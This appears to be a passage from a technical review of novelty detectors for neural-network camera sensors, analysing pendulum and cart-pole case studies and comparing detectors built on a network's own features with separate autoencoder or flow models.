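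The comparison of the 36 configurations also lists only detection rates. A fair ranking needs false-alarm rates too, because a detector that flagged every frame would score 100% in every column. The chosen last-block detector caught 96.35% of the shifted frames and none of the blurred ones. Reading the same maps before pooling would have caught slightly more, at 98.05% and 5.21%.

### Whether the alarms follow the errors

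The next table combines the results for the other six sensors. Each cell gives the mean error, followed in brackets by the percentages of frames that the first-block and last-block detectors flagged.

| Sensor | Blockages | Blur | Fog | Noise | Shifted camera | Splatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.293, normal | 0.197 (22, 2) | 0.620 (100, 100) | 0.148 (100, 18) | 0.958 (12, 38) | 0.903 (100, 100) |
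| C | 1.507 (82, 100) | 0.021, normal | 1.493 (100, 100) | 0.540 (100, 100) | 0.760 (45, 98) | 1.047 (100, 100) |
| D | 1.094 (67, 100) | 0.143 (88, 0) | 0.066, normal | 0.382 (1, 39) | 0.972 (28, 74) | 0.576 (100, 100) |
| E | 1.383 (63, 100) | 0.161 (100, 3) | 1.022 (100, 100) | 0.031, normal | 0.774 (29, 92) | 0.860 (100, 100) |
| F | 1.209 (69, 98) | 0.138 (98, 0) | 1.483 (100, 100) | 0.707 (100, 100) | 0.199, normal | 0.703 (100, 100) |
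| G | 1.296 (49, 100) | 0.069 (100, 10) | 0.975 (100, 100) | 0.155 (100, 100) | 0.660 (26, 42) | 0.055, normal |

The 36 novel pairs fall into two groups. In eight of them the mean error is at most 0.197, or about 11 degrees. In the other 28 it is at least 0.382, or about 22 degrees. Averaging the detection rates within each group gives:

| Detector | Eight pairs with small errors | 28 pairs with large errors |
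|---|---|---|
| First block | 88% | 76% |
| Last block | 17% | 92% |

The last-block detector follows the errors fairly well, flagging most frames when the sensor is badly wrong and few when it is nearly right. The first-block detector flags a larger share of frames when the errors are small. In all 28 pairs with large errors, the last-block detector caught at least as many frames as the first-block detector.

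This somewhat supports the argument that a detector should use features close to the prediction. If the operator can tolerate errors of 11 degrees, the last-block detector alone would be a reasonable choice, since the first-block detector would mostly add unnecessary alarms. Both detectors are necessary if the operator needs the accuracy of one or two degrees that the sensors reach on clean frames.

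However, six of the eight pairs with small errors involve blur. The last-block detector may have flagged few of these frames because the errors were small, or because it can't detect blur. A stronger blur that caused errors of 40 degrees would show which explanation is right, but the tables don't include one. The noisy frames, which caused both small and large errors, give mixed evidence. Sensors B and G had almost equal errors on noisy frames (0.148 and 0.155), but the last-block detector flagged 18% of these frames for one sensor and all of them for the other.

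### Large errors without an alarm

A detector can flag few frames even when the sensor's mean error is large, as happened with sensor D, which trained on clean and foggy frames. Its mean error was between 0.029 and 0.066 (about 2 to 4 degrees) on normal frames and 0.382 (about 22 degrees) on noisy frames. The first-block detector flagged 1.30% of the noisy frames, and the last-block detector flagged 39.06%.

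These averages are enough to show that the first-block detector accepted inaccurate readings. Two points on the unit circle are at most 2 apart. Even if every flagged frame had an error of 2, they would contribute only 0.026 to the mean, so the accepted frames would still average 0.36, or about 21 degrees. The last-block detector might have done better than its detection rate suggests. If the 39% of frames it flagged were as bad as random guesses, they would be more than enough to account for the whole mean error, and the accepted frames could be accurate. We would need the errors for individual frames to know whether they were.

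Both detectors flagged every noisy frame for Sensor A, whose error on them was 0.598. Adding fog to the training set therefore reduced the error by about a third, but it made the first-block detector almost useless for detecting noise. This is probably because the one-class model has to enclose the features of foggy frames as well as clean ones, and the larger region also includes the noisy frames.

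The same problem is more widespread with shifted frames. The first-block detector flagged 75% of them for Sensor A, but between 12% and 45% for the five other sensors that had not trained on shifts. The error fell for only one of those five, Sensor G. For Sensor B it rose from 0.750 to 0.958, or about 57 degrees. The two detectors flagged 12% and 38% of Sensor B's shifted frames, so together they flagged at most half. Even if the estimates for the flagged frames were as bad as random guesses, the rest would be off by an average of about 0.65, or 38 degrees.

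Pulsipher and colleagues suggest that the detectors missed some shifted frames because the shift was very slight. That can't be the whole explanation, because the last-block detector for Sensor A caught 96% of the shifted frames. A developer who adds disturbed images to make a sensor more robust should therefore retest the detector on all the other disturbances, since its detection rates can fall even where the sensor hasn't improved.

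The detectors also accept inaccurate readings on familiar frames. Sensor B had a mean error of 0.293, or about 17 degrees, on blocked frames, the highest of any sensor on images it had trained on. Blocked frames count as normal for Sensor B, and the last-block detector accepted 97% of its normal frames. When a blockage hides the rod completely, the operator gets a guess without an alarm. It would probably help to fit the detector only to training frames that the sensor reads accurately, much as Guérin and colleagues did for classifiers.

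### Alarms on acceptable readings

Sensor F, which trained on clean and shifted frames, shows the opposite mismatch. Its mean error was 0.138 (about 8 degrees) on blurred frames and 0.199 (about 11 degrees) on shifted frames. The first-block detector flagged 97.85% of the blurred frames, which are novel, and accepted 97.20% of the normal frames, which include the shifted ones. The table prints the 97.20% figure for both clean and shifted frames, so it is apparently a combined rate. The operator therefore gets an alarm for almost every blurred frame but hardly any for shifted frames, which the sensor reads less accurately.

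Some of the alarms on blurred frames may still be warranted, because blur tripled sensor F's error, which was 0.046 on clean frames. But an operator who wants an alarm at an error of 8 degrees presumably also wants one at 11 degrees, so no single error tolerance explains both results. The first-block detector is separating unfamiliar frames from familiar ones, as expected from its training. The last-block detector flagged none of the blurred frames, which is more consistent with the errors here.

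Sensor B has a similar mismatch. Its error on noisy frames was about half its error on blocked ones (0.148 against 0.293), but the first-block detector flagged every noisy frame and the last-block detector flagged 18% of them. These two cases are a good reason to display the novelty alarm as a warning that the reading is untested, not as an estimate of its error.

### The cart-pole in a control loop

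In the second case study, the sensor's reading is used to control the process. The network estimates the pole's angle from 128-by-128-pixel greyscale frames. The estimate goes to a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard design that responds to the size of a deviation, its history and its rate of change. The controller's output is rounded to one of two commands, left or right. Pulsipher and colleagues concede that such a controller is not robust for this task, but it works in the undisturbed simulation.

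The cart-pole dataset started with 22,770 frames from 1,000 simulations with random commands. Each simulation ended after 200 steps, or earlier if the pole or cart passed the environment's default limits. Adding a foggy copy of every frame doubled the set to 45,540, so both clear and foggy frames counted as normal. The case study uses one detector, which uses the weighted sum to reduce the 256 maps from the last of the network's five blocks.

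Pulsipher and colleagues then ran four simulations of up to 400 steps, and in three of them a disturbance began after step 150. In the table of results, a high score indicates novelty, as in their plots, but their earlier equations use the opposite sign.

| Disturbance | Present in training | Novelty score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Stayed below the threshold | Pole stayed up |
| Fog | Yes | Stayed below the threshold | Pole stayed up |
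| Splatter | No | Rose above the threshold | Pole fell |
| Square blockages | No | Rose above the threshold | Pole fell |

In the splatter and blockage runs, the network returned wrong angles, the controller acted on them, and the pole soon fell. The detector identified the disturbed frames once they reached the sensor. It raised no alarm in the fog, where the readings were still good.

The four runs can't show whether the detector responds to novelty or to error, because the reading stayed accurate under every familiar disturbance and was badly wrong under every novel one. A run with mild blur would have been more informative, especially since the last-block detectors for the pendulum missed most blurred frames whenever blur was novel.

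The alarm also wasn't connected to anything, so the runs show that the system would have warned an operator, but not that a person or a backup controller could have saved the pole. The scores late in the two failed runs are hard to interpret because the training simulations ended when the pole passed its limit, so a steeply leaning pole is unfamiliar even without splatter. This doesn't affect the first alarms, which came while the pole was still close to upright.

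One run per condition is too few to estimate how often the detector would fail. A stronger test would repeat each disturbance many times at several strengths and compare the number of falls with and without an automatic response to the alarm.

### From simulation to a plant

Pulsipher did most of this work during an internship at ExxonMobil. *SAFE-OCC* lists applying the method to a real process as future research. No independent team appears to have repeated the study, and there don't seem to be any published results from a plant. Pulsipher, Coutinho and Zavala's conference talk on the method, *Computer Vision Aided Process Control*, also relies on simulated environments.

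Some of the same researchers have since built another sensor for a control loop, but without the detector. *A Digital Twin Simulator of a Pastillation Process* (González, Pulsipher and colleagues, 2025) simulates a machine that drops molten product onto a cooled conveyor belt, where it hardens into pellets. A network estimates the pellets' temperature and flow rate from thermal images, and a controller uses the temperature estimate to adjust the belt's speed. The images are simulated, but the pattern of clogged nozzles comes from images of an industrial machine.

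The network's typical temperature error in testing was about 1.2°F. In one control run it was off by about 5°F while the pellets were still very hot, and González and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few images at high temperatures. A novelty detector on the network's features might catch an unusually hot belt. Such images would also be a more realistic test than simulated fog, because the process itself produced them.

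A study by another group is closer to an independent test of the idea. In *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations*, Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues train a network for its original task, freeze it, and fit a version of SVDD to the activations of one hidden layer. In simulations that included both classification and regression, their detectors were competitive with alternatives based on density, covariance and other measures, but no method was best in every setting. They applied the detectors to data such as firewall records, not camera images, so the results provide little evidence about which visual faults a sensor's features would reveal.

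The patent gives the most detail about use in industrial plants. It describes cameras that measure the level of molten polymer in an extruder, or the smoke and flame of a flare stack. In one of its examples of novelty, transparent polymer enters an extruder whose network was trained only on opaque polymer. The alarm would prompt the operators to have the network retrained.

The system in the patent has three parts besides the sensor network. A filtering autoencoder first removes disturbances from the image. A detector then scores the sensor network's own features for novelty, and a second autoencoder scores the original image by its reconstruction error. Both scores can contribute to the alarm.

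Only the filter has published results. On the pendulum images, it reduced the error from 0.598 to 0.057 for noise and from 0.165 to 0.031 for blur, but only from 1.092 to 0.699 for blockages and from 1.141 to 0.991 for fog. Cleaning the image therefore deals with the one disturbance that the last-block detector missed completely for Sensor A. But if the filter replaced a blocked area with a plausible rod at the wrong angle, the sensor network's features might look normal, making detection harder. The second autoencoder still receives the blocked image, so it might detect the blockage.

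The patent also describes sorting 10,000 images of flares into groups by their autoencoder codes. The images that fit no group stood out for their cloud patterns and lighting. Many of these clouds may have no effect on a reading of flame size, so an alarm based on the same codes could go off when the reading is accurate. Pulsipher and colleagues expect this weakness in separate latent models, but neither this example nor their case studies test for it.

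## Measured comparisons between own features and separate latent models

Fitting a detector in each space and running both on the same frames would test whether a separate latent model raises more unnecessary alarms, but *SAFE-OCC* did not do this. Other researchers have compared such detectors, but most changed several things at once, so it is often unclear how much of the difference comes from the space.

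### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison of the pendulum network's last-block features with an autoencoder's codes, both detectors should learn from the same normal frames, because an autoencoder also trained on fog will treat fog as normal. Both should use the same scoring rule. If one uses a one-class SVM and the other uses reconstruction error, the test compares scoring rules as well as representations. Both should also get the same tuning effort, because a layer picked from dozens of configurations using foggy frames has an unfair advantage over an autoencoder with default settings. Finally, both should be tested on the same novel inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

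Comparing the network's features with a latent model's codes using only one score may be inconclusive, because a score can suit one space better than the other. The Mahalanobis distance fails when normal features lie on a circle, but it might work well on the codes of a variational autoencoder, which training gathers into a cloud. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison with several scores. The comparison also needs several sensor networks, because Müller and Hein found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varies significantly between networks.

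No study found so far meets all these conditions for a camera used as a measuring instrument. The closest studies apply the same scoring rule to different inputs.

### The same density model on pixels and on features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied flows, the family of density models that includes Glow. A flow they trained on small ImageNet photographs gave celebrity portraits and pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than ImageNet photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues had found the same kind of failure, and Kirichenko and colleagues looked for its cause inside the model.

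The flow they studied most, RealNVP, is a stack of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels alone and changes every other pixel x to

y = (x + t) · exp(s),

where a small network computes t and s from the pixels that the layer leaves alone. Each changed pixel adds its s to the log-likelihood, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies y, and large values are unlikely under the standard normal distribution at the flow's output. The layer can only have a large s and a small y if −t is an accurate prediction of x.

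Suppose the flow has one such layer and exp(s) is 100. The pixel then contributes s − y²/2 − 0.92 to the log-likelihood. If the prediction is off by 0.01, y is 1 and the contribution is 3.2. The contribution rises to 3.7 if the error is 0.001 and falls to −46 if it is 0.1. The likelihood therefore depends on how well the flow predicts each pixel from its neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in pictures of almost anything. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow on pictures of clothing and found that it could also predict the pixels of handwritten digits, which were not in its training data.

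Flows detected novelty better when trained on high-level features extracted from the images than when trained on pixels. The kind of model was the same, so the input space contributed to the poor detection on pixels. Restricting the capacity of the small networks that compute s and t also improved detection on pixels.

This result supports using features to detect new kinds of object, which is how Kirichenko and colleagues define novelty. It is weak evidence about camera faults. Neighbouring pixels can't predict random noise, so a flow on pixels might detect a noisy frame very well. Kirichenko and colleagues also aimed to detect novelty, not prediction error. A flow on features is still a second model to train and run, and using the sensor network's own features would save only the pass that extracts them.

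### One one-class SVM on several encoders

The most controlled comparison between an autoencoder and a classifier uses three-dimensional shapes instead of images. In *Point Cloud Novelty Detection Based on Latent Representations*, Akahori, Iizuka and colleagues (2024) represented each object as 2,048 points. They used seven classes, including lamps, cars and rifles, and treated each in turn as novel and the other six as normal. An encoder turned each object into a vector, and a one-class SVM scored the vector.

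One study trained three encoders on ModelNet10, a separate collection of 3,991 computer-designed objects. Two came from an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, and the third was PointNet++, a network trained to classify the objects. The study also trained an autoencoder on the normal classes and scored its output in two ways.

| Encoder | Training data | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
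| Autoencoder | ModelNet10 | One-class SVM | 84.1% |
| PointNet++ classifier | ModelNet10 | One-class SVM | 74.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | ModelNet10 | One-class SVM | 64.3% |
| Autoencoder | Normal classes | One-class SVM | 81.7% |
| Autoencoder | Normal classes | Reconstruction error | 62.0% |

The autoencoder's codes outperformed the classifier's features by 9 points, which is evidence against reusing a network's own features. Akahori and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to separate the classes it has seen, and that its features may not suit unseen ones. A network trained only to estimate an angle could have the same weakness. But learning to reconstruct does not guarantee a good latent space, because the variational autoencoder did worse than the classifier.

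PointNet++ had learned to classify a different collection of objects from the one the detector had to judge, so this test did not use a network's features on the data it was trained for. A classifier trained on the six normal classes could have done better or worse. The PointNet++ vectors were also twice as long as the autoencoder's (1,024 numbers against 512).

The last two rows show that changing the score can matter more than changing the space. With the same autoencoder design and training data, the one-class SVM beat reconstruction error by almost 20 points. The choice of one-class model mattered about as much, with average AUROC ranging from 67.9% to 86.8% across four models on the ModelNet10 autoencoder's codes. If a study compares an autoencoder's reconstruction error with a one-class SVM on a network's features, an advantage attributed to the features could therefore come from the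 SVM.

The task was to detect novelty, and there was no prediction to check. Akahori and colleagues do not report running times, but they point out that the encoder needs to be trained only once, because the same codes can be reused for new sets of normal classes.

### Autoencoders that start from the sensor network

In a mixed design, a developer can combine reconstruction error with the sensor network's own features by training an autoencoder on something that network has computed.

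Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, studied novelty detection for a network that predicts a steering angle from road images. They argued that an autoencoder trained on raw images has to learn details that should not affect the steering, such as the shapes of clouds and the colours of shop signs. They therefore trained the autoencoder to reconstruct masks of the pixels that contributed most to the network's prediction. The masks came from VisualBackProp, which combines the network's deep feature maps with its sharper early ones. In a preliminary test, the mask highlighted the edge of the road when the network had trained on real steering angles, but not when it had trained on random ones.

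They also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows x and y of two images:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)).

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the windows, and c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. In one example, adding noise to an image and brightening it produced almost the same squared error (91.7 and 90.6), but SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy image and 0.98 for the brighter one.

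The normal images came from real roads in California, and the novel ones came from a model car on an indoor track. With squared error, masks separated the two sets better than raw images did. This comparison changes only the autoencoder's input, so it is the study's clearest evidence for using what the sensor network has learned. Masks with SSIM separated the two sets best. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for reconstructions of normal images and close to 0 for those of novel images, and the detector flagged all 500 novel images.

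When the novelty was noise added to the road images, noisy and normal images overlapped under squared error, whether the autoencoder used masks or raw images. Of the reported combinations, only masks with SSIM separated them. Chen and colleagues don't report SSIM on raw images, so the masks may have contributed nothing to this result.

The evidence is also mostly histograms, and a road is easy to distinguish from an indoor track. The explicit target was novelty, and Chen and colleagues note that the steering angle may be correct even for an unfamiliar image. They give no running times, but their autoencoder is small, with about 1.2 million weights for images of 60 by 160 pixels. The detector must also compute a mask for every frame.

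*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) attaches a decoder directly to a classifier's feature layers and reconstructs the image from the classifier's own features. If an adversarial change disturbs those features, the decoder should produce a poor copy of the image. On 1,000 handwritten digits, two kinds of attack moved the features by average distances of 103 and 96, while random noise of the same nominal strength moved them by 36. A second, smaller autoencoder learns the usual difference between a normal image and its copy, and that autoencoder's reconstruction error is the novelty score.

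On handwritten digits, DAFAR detected every image altered by one standard attack, at every strength tested, with a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. On CIFAR-10, it detected all of them at most strengths, with a false-alarm rate of 3.49%. It detected more of the weak attacks than MagNet, an earlier defence that uses an autoencoder independent of the classifier. This result favours using the classifier's own features, but the two systems also score images differently, so the features may not explain DAFAR's advantage.

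Liu and colleagues trained DAFAR's classifier and decoder together, minimising the sum of the classification loss and the reconstruction error, so a developer cannot simply add the detector to a finished sensor network. The classifier's accuracy on digits barely changed (99.24%, compared with 99.14% for the ordinary network), but a plant would have to validate the new network again. The tests covered only adversarial images, mostly from attackers who did not know about the detector, and the detector's task was to identify altered images. Each image needs a pass through a decoder about as large as the feature layers, and on CIFAR-10 the optional second autoencoder adds about 3.2 million weights.

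*MaRS* (2026), a method for medical images, reconstructs an image's features instead of the image itself. A frozen network turns the image into a vector z, and an autoencoder trained on vectors from normal images reconstructs it as ẑ. The novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance of the residual z − ẑ, so a small error counts heavily in a feature that the autoencoder normally reconstructs almost perfectly. *MaRS* takes its features from a general pretrained network, but the same steps would work on a sensor network's own features and would add a small second model without changing the sensor network.

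### One latent space for classifying and detecting

A developer can also make the sensor network itself a variational autoencoder. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network that maps each image to a code. A decoder reconstructs the image from the code, and the network assigns the image to the class whose learned centre, called a prototype, is nearest to the code. The novelty score is the higher, after normalisation, of the reconstruction error and a measure of the code's distances from the prototypes.

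The table compares its AUROC on novelties that resemble the training images with that of two detectors that use the features of ordinary classifiers. Orglmeister and colleagues took the results for the other detectors from OpenOOD, a public benchmark, instead of training those networks themselves.

| Training images | Prototypical autoencoder | Nearest neighbour on classifier features | Mahalanobis on classifier features |
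|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.9% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 90.5% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet | 69.6% | 80.8% | 68.3% |

On photographs, the network's own features detect novelty better than the separately learned latent models with a nearest-neighbour score, but worse with a Mahalanobis distance. Testing only one of these scores would therefore support a conclusion about the spaces that the other contradicts.

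The shared space also made the classifier less accurate. On CIFAR-100 it reached 48.8%, compared with 77.1% for the network behind the nearest-neighbour detector. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classification and the description of normal images interfere with each other when the images are diverse. This is a serious drawback, since the plant needs the sensor's readings in the first place.

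The method did better on images from a camera mounted on a commuter train. The normal images were crops of people and trains, and the novel ones were 5,001 crops that an automatic system had wrongly picked out as objects. The AUROC was 88.8%, among the best of the methods tested, and the classification accuracy of about 99.5% matched that of the others. Orglmeister and colleagues attribute the improvement to the images showing similar objects from the same angles. A fixed camera in a plant would have the same advantage. However, they gave the reconstruction loss 100 times its usual weight to improve detection, apparently after seeing results on the same novel crops.

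The task was again to detect novelty, although the novel railway crops were also real mistakes by an earlier stage of the system. Orglmeister and colleagues report no running times, but each image must pass through the encoder, the decoder and a pretrained network that compares the image with its reconstruction.

### Complete monitors side by side

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three complete monitors on 79 test sets. ALOOC reconstructs the image with a separate model for each class, Outside-the-Box uses the classifier's own hidden activations, and ODIN uses the confidence of the classifier's output. All three monitored a small convolutional network trained on either German traffic signs or CIFAR-10.

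The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong. In this table, the MCC measures how well each monitor detects novelty.

| Normal images | Novel images | ALOOC (separate) | Outside-the-Box (own features) | ODIN (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
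| German signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| German signs | Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy fog | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| German signs | Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| German signs | Rotated | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotated | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| German signs | Adversarial | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
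| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.06 |

The network's own features did better than reconstruction on all three sets of new classes, though neither did well. Reconstruction had the only strong results, on snowy signs and foggy photographs, but it was worse than guessing on foggy signs. Over all 79 sets, Ferreira and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the monitors.

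The thresholds make these figures hard to interpret. For ALOOC, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the average reconstruction loss on each class's training images, which would flag a large share of normal images. The other monitors used a different kind of threshold, so the monitors' false-alarm rates were not equal. An MCC of zero can mean that the features contain no information about the fog, or that the threshold is so far off that the monitor classifies every image the same way. AUROC, which does not depend on a chosen threshold, would have distinguished these two cases.

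Some of the published error rates also seem to be wrong. On CIFAR-10, ODIN's rate of missed novelties is 81% for adversarial, rotated, snowy and foggy images, while its false-alarm rate varies from 8% to 32%. With a fixed threshold and normal images from one source, the false-alarm rate should stay about the same and the missed rate should vary, so the two rates may be swapped. The MCC is the same whichever class counts as positive, so a swap wouldn't affect the table.

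Ferreira and colleagues also measured how adding a detector affected the classifier's decisions on normal images. They scored the system on correct predictions and counted unnecessary alarms against it. On German signs, the classifier alone had an MCC of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 with Outside-the-Box and 0.51 with ALOOC. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.74 to 0.61 with Outside-the-Box and 0.53 with ALOOC. These results agree with the expectation that a separate model raises more unnecessary alarms, but the unequal thresholds could also explain them.

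This is one of the few studies that measured running time and memory use. ALOOC took 0.22 seconds per image, Outside-the-Box 0.05 and ODIN 0.02, although the three ran on different software libraries. ALOOC needed 98.9 megabytes because it used a separate 2.3-megabyte model for each of the 43 classes of German traffic signs, while Outside-the-Box needed 6.4 megabytes. A pendulum network has no classes, so ALOOC would need only one model for it.

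The vision-based landing study by Dario and colleagues has no autoencoder, but one of its two monitors checks image properties independently of the runway network. The other reads that network's own features. Both are judged on how well they detect prediction errors. The published shares can be converted into the percentages of wrong and correct readings that each monitor flagged. The corrupted images here are those with the heaviest of three levels of corruption.

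| Test images | Image check: wrong readings flagged | Image check: correct readings flagged | Last-layer monitor: wrong readings flagged | Last-layer monitor: correct readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Fog | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Brightness | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Frosted blur | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Defocus blur | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
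| Noise | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image check flags wrong and correct readings at almost the same rate in every row, so its flags indicate that an image looks unusual but hardly help identify wrong readings. The last-layer monitor does better on uncorrupted and foggy images, where it flags wrong readings at more than twice the rate of correct ones. This is some of the best evidence that a network's own features can help detect its errors.

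Under defocus blur and noise, however, the monitor flags correct readings more often than wrong ones. This may be because it checks a vector for each runway the network detects. If noise makes the network miss the runway, there may be no vector to check, so the monitor does not flag the error. A network that always outputs an angle would not have this problem.

### Recent work in medicine and robotics

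Studies from 2025 mostly compare different ways of using a single network. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of three medical imaging benchmarks, found that detectors using a classifier's hidden features clearly outperformed those using its outputs. Of the four best methods, one measures the Mahalanobis distance at several layers and another only at the layer before the output. These results support using hidden features, but they don't show whether an autoencoder would have done better. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the distribution of pixel intensities alone can rival deeper layers, so a medical comparison should include this simple baseline.

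*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) applies the Mahalanobis distance to the inputs of a policy, the network that chooses a robot's movements, in a rice-scooping task. Each observation becomes a vector of 1,056 numbers, of which 1,024 describe two camera images and 32 describe the robot's pose. The policy already computes this vector, so computing the distance adds little work. But an unusual pose could raise the distance even if both images are familiar. The study does not compare the vector with a separate latent model.

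### The evidence by type of novelty

The table below includes only studies that compared spaces. "None found" means that no relevant measurements have been found so far, but some may exist, particularly in robotics and medical imaging. The gaps in the second column include blur, noise and blockages, three of the six disturbances in the pendulum tests.

| Type of novelty | Own or classifier features against a separate latent model | Mixed designs | Own features against simple image properties |
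|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | Own features ahead in three image tests (Ferreira and colleagues); autoencoder ahead of borrowed classifier features on 3D shapes (Akahori and colleagues) | Ahead of classifier features on digits; on photographs, the result depends on the score (Orglmeister and colleagues) | None found |
| New surroundings | None found | Saliency masks ahead of raw images (Chen and colleagues) | None found |
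| Fog | Reconstruction ahead on photographs, worse than chance on signs (Ferreira and colleagues) | None found | Own features catch fewer errors but follow them better (Dario and colleagues) |
| Snow | Reconstruction ahead on signs, both at chance on photographs (Ferreira and colleagues) | None found | None found |
| Blur | None found | None found | Neither follows errors well (Dario and colleagues) |
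| Noise | None found | Masks no better than raw images with squared error (Chen and colleagues) | Image check flags everything; own features miss 94% of errors (Dario and colleagues) |
| Brightness | None found | None found | Image check flags everything; own features miss 66% of errors (Dario and colleagues) |
| Rotation | Both near chance (Ferreira and colleagues) | None found | None found |
| Blockages | None found | None found | None found |
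| Adversarial changes | Neither reliable (Ferreira and colleagues) | Ahead of a system with a separate autoencoder on weak attacks (Liu and colleagues) | None found |

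## Novel inputs that the features do not show

Akahori and colleagues suggested that their classifier's features did worse than an autoencoder's codes because a classifier learns only to separate the classes it has seen. If so, some novel inputs may not differ from familiar ones in a sensor network's own features, and no one-class model fitted to those features could detect them.

### How training removes colour

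Suppose a small network has to distinguish squares from discs. Let a be the outline (1 for a square, −1 for a disc) and c the colour (1 for red, −1 for blue), with both colours equally common among squares and among discs. The network computes one feature, h = ua + wc, which is also its prediction of a. Training minimises the mean squared error plus weight decay, a small penalty on large weights:

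E[(a − h)²] + λ(u² + w²) = (1 − u)² + w² + λ(u² + w²).

Any nonzero w makes this sum larger, so training drives w to 0. With λ = 0.01, the best u is 1/(1 + λ) = 0.99. A square of a new colour with c = 5 then has h = 0.99 + 0 × 5 = 0.99, the same as every red or blue square, so it gets the same novelty score.

If all the training shapes have the same colour, the weight w may stay nonzero. Let c be the difference from that colour, so that c = 0 for every training image. The error then doesn't depend on w, and without weight decay w stays at its random starting value. If that value is 0.3, a new colour with c = 5 changes h by 1.5, which a detector could easily catch. But if weight decay reduces w by 0.01% at each step, less than 1% of it is left after 50,000 steps.

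Convolutional networks contain plenty of information about colour before training. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that an object's colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet (an early image classifier), but less accurately from the dense layers after it.

Failing to flag a green square as novel does no harm if the network still classifies it as a square. In the pendulum task, a missed novel input could do harm. Suppose a hose hangs at 40 degrees in front of the rod, which is at a different angle. A network that has only learned to find a long straight edge may return the hose's angle, and its features may look like those of an ordinary rod at 40 degrees. The operator would then get a wrong reading and no alarm.

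### Missing evidence and diluted evidence

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors that use a classifier's features test whether the features are unusual rather than whether the image is novel. It describes two ways such detectors can fail. Novel and normal images can have the same features, or their features can differ in ways that hardly affect the detector's distance measure.

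The paper demonstrates this lack of a difference with a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), using dogs as the novel class. The network classified its three training classes with 95% accuracy, but a Mahalanobis detector on its features had an AUROC of only 53.7% for dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and in a two-dimensional projection, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

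The paper then estimated how much this matters for four networks trained on ImageNet. For each, it trained a linear classifier on labelled features of normal and novel images, then tested it on images the classifier hadn't seen. Even with these labels, which real detectors don't have, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder novel sets from the normal images. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these features. Even for the largest model it tested, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes.

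"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. In the earlier example, normal pendulum frames lie on a circle and frames from a covered lens lie at its centre. No straight line separates the two, so the linear classifier would have an AUROC of 50%, while a nearest-neighbour detector would detect every covered-lens frame. The estimate also covers only the layer before the output, and earlier layers may contain more evidence.

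A detector that combines many features can also miss a fault that changes only one of them. Suppose a layer has 256 independent, standardised features with normal distributions, and a fault moves one of them by three standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector that uses only that feature detects 66% of the faulty frames. The Mahalanobis distance over all 256 features detects about 3%, because random variation in the other 255 obscures the change. A detector that uses only some other feature detects just 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate, so the developer would have to know the fault in advance to pick the right feature.

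To measure this effect, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* computed principal components from normal and novel features together, then ran the Mahalanobis detector on the 32, 64, 128 or 256 components that gave the highest AUROC. This unfair advantage raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In one vision transformer, however, the 32 components that were best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which use only normal images to determine which directions matter, gave little or no improvement in the transformers.

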